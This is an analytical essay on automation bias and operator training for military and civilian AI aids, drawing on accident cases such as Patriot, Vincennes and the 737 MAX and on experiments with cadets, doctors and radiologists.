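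Correction in use also requires a force to admit its mistakes. Pentagon officials plan to hold back the Minab report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. Its own developers and instructors may already know the findings, but allied forces and outside researchers have to learn from leaks.

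At a congressional human rights commission's hearing on 16 September, witnesses questioned whether human approval means much at this pace. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her doubt is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, but neither DASH nor the published accounts of Maven give a rate at which operators catch wrong recommendations, so it can't be checked against them.

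### When an update changes the errors

Early fielding depends on frequent updates, which can undo what operators have learned. Even an update that makes an aid more accurate overall can change where it fails, so that operators' expectations about its failures are suddenly wrong.

In the earlier test of 2,000 tracks, the aid mislabelled 40 silent aircraft and 19 others. Suppose that crews have since learned to check silent tracks. They catch 32 of the 40 errors there and four of the other 19, which leaves 23 uncorrected. The developer then retrains the aid. It now mislabels only five silent aircraft, but it makes 16 new errors on helicopters that answer the identification query, so its total falls from 59 errors to 40. Crews still check the silent tracks and catch four of the five errors there, but only seven of the 35 on other aircraft. That leaves 29 errors uncorrected, six more than before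 the retraining.

Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They call an update compatible if the new version stays correct where users have learned to rely on the old one. One of their measures of compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In experiments, online workers decided when to accept a simulated AI's advice, and a more accurate but incompatible update could reduce the team's performance. The researchers also retrained models on data about criminal reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates.

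The proposed remedy is to penalise new errors more heavily than old ones during retraining. The developer sets the penalty, and a heavier one preserves more of what users know but may reduce accuracy. The workers did a simple task for small payments, so the size of the effect may be very different in a trained air-defence crew.

The compatibility score can also hide the problem. In the air-defence example, the new aid correctly labels 1,925 of the 1,941 tracks that the old one labelled correctly, a score of more than 99 percent. The other 16 matter because they are all tracks on which crews have learned to accept the aid's label.

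A programme can find such errors with little effort by running both versions overnight on the same recorded tracks and listing each track that only the new version gets wrong. If all of these are silent tracks, which crews already check, a written notice may be enough. If they include helicopters, a few crews should try the new version, and every crew should practise on the new errors before its console switches over. Crews who learned to catch 13 of the 16 helicopter errors would leave 19 errors uncorrected in total, fewer than with the old version. An update that changes the screen or the operator's role needs a fuller joint test.

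All of this might fit into 30 days for one aid at a few airfields. It is much harder for general-purpose models, which do many tasks, often with no single right answer to check their output against. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier vendors on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 releases a year, or about one every eleven days. The Pentagon also cannot add a penalty for new errors to a vendor's training process unless the vendor agrees.

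ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes a system that the Pentagon asked companies for in early 2026 to speed up this work. The system would test newly released models on military tasks and measure whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. It could give instructors a list of new errors soon after each release, but crews would still need time to practise handling them.

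Critics would therefore let office software follow the 30-day target and make weapons and targeting tools wait until their operators have retrained. Defenders of speed reply that a delayed update leaves crews with faults that the developer has already fixed and an enemy may have learned to exploit. For an urgent fix, a commander could install the new version at once and order a second check on every track until the crews have practised with it, though they might not have time for those checks in a large raid.

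## Can trained crews make up for a design fault? The accident record

All four positions leave the crew some checking to do, and investigators have recorded several accidents in which that check failed. Four well-documented cases involve soldiers with a Patriot battery, sailors on an AEGIS cruiser, airline pilots and car owners. The relevant facts in each case are what the system did, what the operators had learned, how much time they had, what investigators blamed and what changed afterwards.

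### Patriot, 2003

The US Army sent Patriot batteries to the 2003 Iraq war to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged them a substantial success at that job because they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The batteries were also involved in three friendly-fire incidents. On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed its two crew members. Two days later, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt. About a week later, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

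The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the Tornado's loss, which closely resembles the invented one at the airfield. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait, and its IFF transponder did not respond, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. As the aircraft began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

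The crew were fully trained and followed the rules of engagement. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their course had not focused on false alarms or Iraq's weapons. They also had a poor picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A habit of waiting might therefore have saved the aircraft. But the crew would have had to wait while their screen showed a missile heading for them, and if the missile had been real, the delay could have killed them. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because operators had so little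 time and information with which to overrule the machine.

The F/A-18 was lost after an attempt to add a human check went wrong, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the 1970s and led the Army's review of its operators' performance. After the Tornado incident, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time for a second look.

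Radar interference then produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. A new procedure had made safety depend on him remembering which mode the batteries were in.

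That automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft it could misidentify. Patriot works much lower, in more crowded air. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It reversed that instruction after the 1991 Gulf War, in which it considered Patriot a success, and by 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default, as Kahn and colleagues report. Over the same period, the Army cut its crews' training and experience level, according to Hawley.

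*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that the system could misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and instructors did not teach crews about it. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

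The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, AEGIS and other air-defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's operating rules, displays and software did not suit a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while its batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles.

Even a very rare mistake matters when so many friendly aircraft are flying. Patriot crews shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count, two of the US batteries' eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were of friendly aircraft. Ding includes the F-16 incident and gives three in twelve, or 25 percent. A commander who saw only the rate per sortie would have thought the system was far safer to follow than it was.

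The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, and said this would require changing software, displays and training together. As a cruder, immediate fix, the US Air Force, which controlled the airspace, stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Later the Army increased oversight of firing decisions, added similar incidents to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that Army researchers built for less experienced crews.

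In 2017 Hawley judged these changes inadequate. Courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. His account is evidence against relying on a few extra lessons, but it does not show what the much longer training he recommends would achieve. He is not optimistic about longer training either, because he thinks people are very poor at supervising a nearly autonomous machine.

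### AEGIS and the Vincennes, 1988

The crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* had more time than the Patriot crew, and their data was correct. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, they mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, and their two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

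The ship's AEGIS system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Kahn and colleagues see this as bias against the machine because the Navy taught its sailors to rely on their own judgement.

Although the data were correct, the design may still have been poor. Ding points out that the display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. In the middle of a battle, sailors had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built AEGIS, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. He asked for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s but was overruled.

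A change in track numbers may also have misled the crew. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, AEGIS automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. A sailor who asked about track 4474 would then have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. AEGIS had no alert for such a change. Alternatively, the crew may have misread the airliner's falling range as falling altitude.

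Earlier tests had given the Navy little chance to find these problems, because crews that could anticipate an attack had less need to interpret their displays. GAO, which had interviewed officials before the accident, reported that test crews could work out the direction, timing and type of each simulated attack. Threats came from a predictable area, and other aircraft left the range just before an event.

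Investigators mainly blamed human error under stress, including the crew's tendency to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. Ding notes that the 153-page official report never mentions RCA. The Navy later set up a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which worked on displays as well as team training.

### Two services with similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with AEGIS to show how organisations shape automation bias. The two systems do similar work and can both launch missiles without a person's approval, but the services used them very differently.

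| | Army, Patriot | Navy, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Often put inexperienced soldiers in key posts | Several qualified sailors help to identify each track |
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 | A preference for human decisions, even when automatic functions are on |
| Training | Routine drills and trust in the system | Continuous training and warnings that equipment can fail |
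| Worst accident | Three friendly aircrew killed in two shootdowns, 2003 | 290 civilians killed, 1988 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the table shows that staffing and doctrine also differed. The missions differed too. Patriot crews in Iraq were looking mainly for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for discussion. The battery that shot down the Tornado was also short of communications equipment.

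The two systems also differed in design. AEGIS crews could turn on automation separately for IFF queries, identification and firing. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the engagement. The Navy's apparent advantage in doctrine may therefore be partly due to a design that gave sailors more choices.

A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes*, warned sailors that IFF equipment might malfunction and told them to bring as many air units as possible to the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, so a sailor who followed the manual might also have fired on the Tornado.

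The comparison supports the narrower claim that doctrine and training can influence the kind of mistake a crew makes. Army crews accepted a wrong classification, while a Navy crew misread correct data. A handful of accidents is far too few to show which service made fewer mistakes per aircraft tracked.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Airline pilots have to qualify on each type of aircraft they fly, so the 737 MAX is a harder test of whether training can make up for a design fault. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down. This software was meant to help prevent a stall, but it relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft, and false readings from that sensor activated it.

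Boeing's hazard analysis assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement at once, pull back on the control column and correct the trim, which sets the angle of the tail. It also assumed that if the problem continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric trim. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the two crashes and an earlier flight that survived the same fault. Kahn and colleagues quote its finding that the pilots' responses "did not match the assumptions" on which Boeing had based its hazard ratings.

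The board also found a weakness in Boeing's simulator trials of those assumptions, which reproduced MCAS moving the tail but not the sensor failure behind it. On the real flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude readings disagree, so the airline crews had to diagnose several problems at once, while the test pilots had only one.

The earlier flight took place in the same aircraft the day before the first crash. Its crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. A crew could therefore overcome the fault, even though pilots' manuals did not yet describe MCAS.

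After Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots to use the memorised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. For the next four months, written instructions were the main protection against a known and deadly fault. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the electric trim as instructed, but they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. They appear to have switched the power back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again and the plane crashed, about six minutes after takeoff.

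Experts still argue over how well that crew handled the aircraft's speed. But a safety case that relied on a startled crew to carry out several steps correctly, in the right order and at the right speed, was weak even with qualified pilots. Kahn and colleagues suggest that Boeing may also have broken its own principle of designing for what crews already know from training and experience.

Regulators let the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020, after changes to both the software and the training. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep nose-up angle, and cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can counter with the column. Airlines also had to give MAX pilots simulator training. Because the software and training changed together, we cannot tell from the aircraft's later record how much each contributed.

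### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's customers get no such training. Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. Most people learn what it can do by driving, and Tesla may change the software overnight and explain the update only in written notes. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers can start to misuse such systems after only a few trips.

Expert knowledge did not fully protect against inattention either. Shortly before the first fatal US Autopilot crash, in 2016, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the system himself. He wrote that he had missed his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. In the fatal crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

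The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later examined nearly a thousand crashes. It linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes, but also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Many drivers had time to react. NHTSA found that in 59 crashes the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them new software. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering function, and suspended drivers from using that function if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla offered a written summary but required no training, and owners could ignore some of the new safety features.

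NHTSA closed its inquiry in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update had worked. When Kahn and colleagues published their study that November, the effect of the changes was still unclear. The Tesla case is good evidence that a company should not assume people it has not trained will supervise carefully. It is not direct evidence that training would have helped, because nobody compared trained owners with untrained ones.

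### Accidents that begin in development

Ding argues that military software accidents often begin when officials write the requirements and contractors design the system, sometimes decades before the operators involved first see it. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that mattered for safety were made at the concept stage.

He contrasts this argument with two older theories. Normal accidents theory holds that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems where one fault quickly sets off another. High-reliability theory holds that certain organisations can prevent them through experienced operators, respect for expertise and a habit of learning from failure. In his view, both focus too much on what happens after a system enters service.

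He criticises the waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the system, and operators have little say until the final tests. Confusing displays can then survive into service, as on the *Vincennes*. Developers may not learn how crews will use the machine. When testers find a fault, correcting it may cost too much, so it stays and the crew has to manage it.

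A Patriot failure in 1991 shows how a small misunderstanding between developers and crews can be deadly. The software lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. An Iraqi missile got through and killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Crews might have made up for the fault by restarting the computer regularly if somebody had told them clearly how often to do it.

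Poor system development can also undermine operator training. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The crew were tired and had too little training on the ship's touch-screen steering. Investigators also found poor technical documentation, which would have hampered even a well-run training programme. The captain had begun routinely using a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he did not understand all the automatic functions.

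Ding contrasts the three accidents with the planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had built it in short cycles with regular feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the developers made several repairs within 12 hours, with advice from users. Ding concedes that this was a single mission, and that a mistake would have had less serious consequences than in the three accidents.

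Ding's argument explains why crews inherited these faults, but it is weaker as a general theory of accidents. The waterfall model was standard in US military software, so it must also have produced many systems that never had a comparable disaster, and Ding does not compare accident rates between the two ways of working. Training may also help even when a fault began early in development. A better display could have helped the *Vincennes* crew, but so could a drill in which one sailor read out successive altitudes before anyone fired.

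### The accidents that never happened

A few accidents are enough to disprove the claim that qualified operators will always catch a fault. They can also show that an organisation knew about a problem and left the crew to deal with it, as the Army did with Patriot's misclassifications. But they cannot show how often operators catch faults.

Accident reports alone cannot show how well training protects against a design fault, because they leave out the crews that corrected it. Suppose 200 crews meet the same fault and 190 correct it in time. Training is excellent protection here, but investigators will still write ten reports, all about crews that failed. The reports could look the same if only ten crews had met the fault and all of them had missed it, even though training would then have given no protection.

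Successful corrections are often poorly recorded. Hawley mentions reports of close calls between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in 1991, but they are anecdotes. The Lion Air crew who landed safely reported some of their instrument problems but not that they had switched off the electric trim, so the engineers and the next day's pilots lacked the most useful clue. A full account might have prevented the first crash.

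Who investigates an accident also affects the findings. Ding argues that military operators usually staff accident boards and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Researchers who study displays and software may lean toward blaming the design. Anyone who already knows the outcome can find a clue that the crew should have noticed. Hawley made that objection when an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case.

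These older systems also differ from the AI now entering service. In a 2026 policy paper, the US advocacy group ARI notes that Patriot and AEGIS follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace how an input led to an output. Investigators of the Tornado's loss could identify a specific fault: Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were too broad. If a trained model had made the same mistake, they might have found no such rule to tighten.

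## How much does training reduce wrong reliance on AI? The experiments

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters know how often each person received wrong advice and how often that person followed it. To measure the effect of training, they need to compare similar trained and untrained groups using the same aid. They also need to count how often people reject correct advice. The best-known recent studies of soldiers and doctors don't have an untrained group.

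### What psychologists found before modern AI

Psychologists first tested such training on simulated flight tasks. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, gave people an imperfect aid and varied their instructions. People who had learned about automation bias made fewer errors of commission than those who had not, but just as many errors of omission. Pairs did no better than people working alone, which counts against relying on a second operator to catch errors.

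The difference may arise because wrong advice gives a trained person something to check, while nothing on the screen reminds her of her training when the aid gives no advice.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested training through practice instead of instruction. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced failures of the aid during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. With so few participants, a change in checking was easier to detect than a change in mistakes.

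In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. This is compatible with the two experiments, because training can reduce errors without preventing them all.

A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An air-defence operator whose aid is right 97% of the time may therefore be harder to train than a volunteer whose aid is wrong half the time. Many experimenters use the less accurate kind of aid because rare errors take too long to collect, so their results may overstate how careful people would be at a real console.

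### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times and then classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The experiment randomized whether the recommendation was right.

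They also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

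The percentages include every change of answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. A participant who gave up a bad guess for good advice counts the same as one who gave up a right answer for bad advice, so the curve measures over-reliance only indirectly. The study also did not assign people to learn about AI, and those who had learned about it probably differed from the rest in other ways. Few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

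Still, the curve is a reason to worry about one-hour lectures. Its peak lies close to the average score, so a short lesson might move a complete novice to the point where people are easiest to persuade.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some Estonian students in their last year of high school to read a short text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. All the students then solved maths puzzles with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce that share. However, according to a University of Warwick summary, students who had read the text ignored more of the correct recommendations.

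Practice may work better than reading. In a controlled study of 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, some attended a two-hour workshop on how language models fail, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Two days later, those pupils showed less uncritical reliance on an AI system than the other pupils and asked it more follow-up questions. This result doesn't show whether the effect would last a year, which is how long an air-defence crew may have to remember its course.

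Knowing more about AI may also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people using AI scored three points better than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This fits poorly with a curve on which the most knowledgeable people are the best calibrated, although judging your own score and judging a machine's advice are different skills.

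### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide and so had a fair chance of spotting bad advice.

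| Measure, for AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Adjusted probability of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The top two rows both measure how often people followed wrong advice, but they use different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, the chance of following it when it was wrong is about twice as high. The second row gives that chance, adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, and background and trust in AI. A commander who wants to know how an operator will handle a wrong label needs the second row.

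By either measure, the cadets made less than half as many of these errors as the civilians. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted figures do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians), but the cadets' result comes from only 20 errors.

The bottom row is probably misleading in suggesting that cadets were just as averse to algorithms as civilians. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The reported total is 516, so it must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw the AI recommend "friendly" and kept her answer would therefore count as having rejected correct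 advice.

If cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, they already agreed with the advice in roughly 200 of their 229 recorded rejections. The same calculation for civilians gives about 410 of 718. On those figures, cadets rejected correct advice in about half of the rounds where it contradicted their first answer, and civilians in about four-fifths. The estimate is rough because participants practised without time pressure. But cadets may well have handled correct advice better than civilians too, and the published rates would not show it.

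The figure of 8.3 percent also does not mean that cadets caught the other 91.7 percent of the AI's errors. Some cadets gave the wrong answer first and the AI confirmed it, so the error stood although nobody switched. *From Text to Trust* (2025) would include those cases, because it measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person's own decision matched. That is a better guide to how many errors get through, but it also counts mistakes that people would have made alone as over-reliance.

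The design of the West Point experiment also left no way to measure errors of omission.

### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that West Point's training helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. Cadets and civilians differed in many other ways. West Point selects its students, who have also chosen a military career. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, for a tiny bonus on their course mark. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries, so an American cadet's results might be compared with those of a student in Japan or Sweden.

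The gap in skill may matter most. In the practice attempts, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent. With only two possible answers, the civilians did barely better than chance, even though they had no time limit and got feedback after every attempt. People who cannot do a task have a good reason to take advice about it. The statistical adjustment includes practice accuracy, but five attempts measure skill only crudely.

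The surveys also took place three years apart. Civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and cadets answered in 2025. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft's tail doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of participants' first answers, but less obviously so of their decision to trust an AI's correction.

There is weak evidence that lessons about AI don't explain why the cadets followed less wrong advice than the civilians. The cadets scored higher on AI background, 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from zero to one. But once the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet or a civilian, their regression found no significant relationship between AI background and following wrong advice. The evidence is weak because a straight-line model could miss the hump that Horowitz and Kahn had found earlier. The difference may instead come from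 something else about cadets, such as their skill at the task, a habit of checking, or taking the exercise seriously.

West Point could find out by teaching an AI course to a random half of a year group in the autumn and to the rest in the spring, and testing everybody in between. Both groups would be cadets of the same year, so selection would no longer explain a difference in their results.

### Reliance on other people's tests

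Participants also learned that their adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for the well-tested advisers and 4.6 percent for the others. Civilians' rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

In the study's summary statistics, the overall switching rate for cadets is 14 percent, about twice those figures. So the contrast between the two kinds of adviser is safer to use than either percentage.

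That contrast looks like calibrated trust, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat it as a sign of good training. But in the experiment, the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, regardless of what they said about testing, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often. The cadets could not have known this. They responded to the claim about testing as a good instructor would want, but this did not protect them from wrong recommendations.

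An incomplete test report can do more harm when operators have been taught well to rely on test evidence. For example, the airfield's aid could be truthfully certified as meeting its specification even though the engineers had barely tested it on silent aircraft. A well-trained operator who read the certificate would trust the aid more, even on those aircraft, and might be less safe there than an operator who ignored certificates.

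### Doctors who had taken a course

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, of Lahore University of Management Sciences, led two trials with doctors that people often cite in arguments about training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the first, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

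Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other.

The gap was probably wider in the cases with flawed recommendations, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT at all.

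A 20-hour course, longer than many armed forces would give, left doctors vulnerable to bad advice. It is harder to say how vulnerable, because the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group that worked without AI. Suppose doctors score 75 percent alone and 85 percent with good advice. A doctor who rejected all three flawed recommendations and solved those cases herself would average 80 percent, five points below the error-free group, without ever wrongly relying on the AI. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the missing good advice.

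The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who had not taken the course. Such doctors might also have lost 14 points, which would make the course useless, or they might have lost 30, which would make it very valuable. The result shows that such a course does not make doctors immune to wrong reliance on AI, but not whether the course helped or by how much.

### Years in the job

Operators also learn from experience, and studies of radiologists show how far it protects them from relying on wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but twelve of the other forty were wrong.

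| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners, but they still got most of the mammograms wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to these errors, much as forty raids with a perfect aid would at the airfield's training school.

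*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a larger benefit from seniority. Among 20 trainee radiologists who judged written cases, the odds of being misled by a wrong estimate were about one-eleventh as high for those at the higher level of training. The researchers want larger trials to confirm that figure. Both studies measure knowledge of radiology, not AI, and an armed force that moves its operators to new posts every two years cannot easily build up equivalent expertise in its own field.

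AI can change where people look, which makes it harder for experience to prevent errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent. Readers looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. The missed cancers are errors of omission, the kind that instructions failed to reduce in Skitka's experiment.

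### Changing the screen instead

In their second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the training the same and changed what the doctors saw. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations again contained planted errors in three. Every doctor had taken a course, which had to last at least ten hours according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two warning cues. The first cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations. The second rated each recommendation with a number and a coloured traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

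The doctors with cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The two trials used different doctors, different versions of ChatGPT and different comparisons, so this result doesn't show that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

The cues may have worked by making doctors pay attention, or by giving them a second opinion. If they worked as a second opinion, planted errors are an easy test, because nothing would have led the three other models to make the same errors. But models trained on similar data may make the same natural mistakes. At the airfield, a second aid trained on the same recordings as the first would probably show a green light beside a wrong "hostile" label on a silent jet.

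A warning can also come before the task starts. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in their own decisions. An instructor could give such a warning in class or a designer could put it on the screen, so training and design sometimes overlap.

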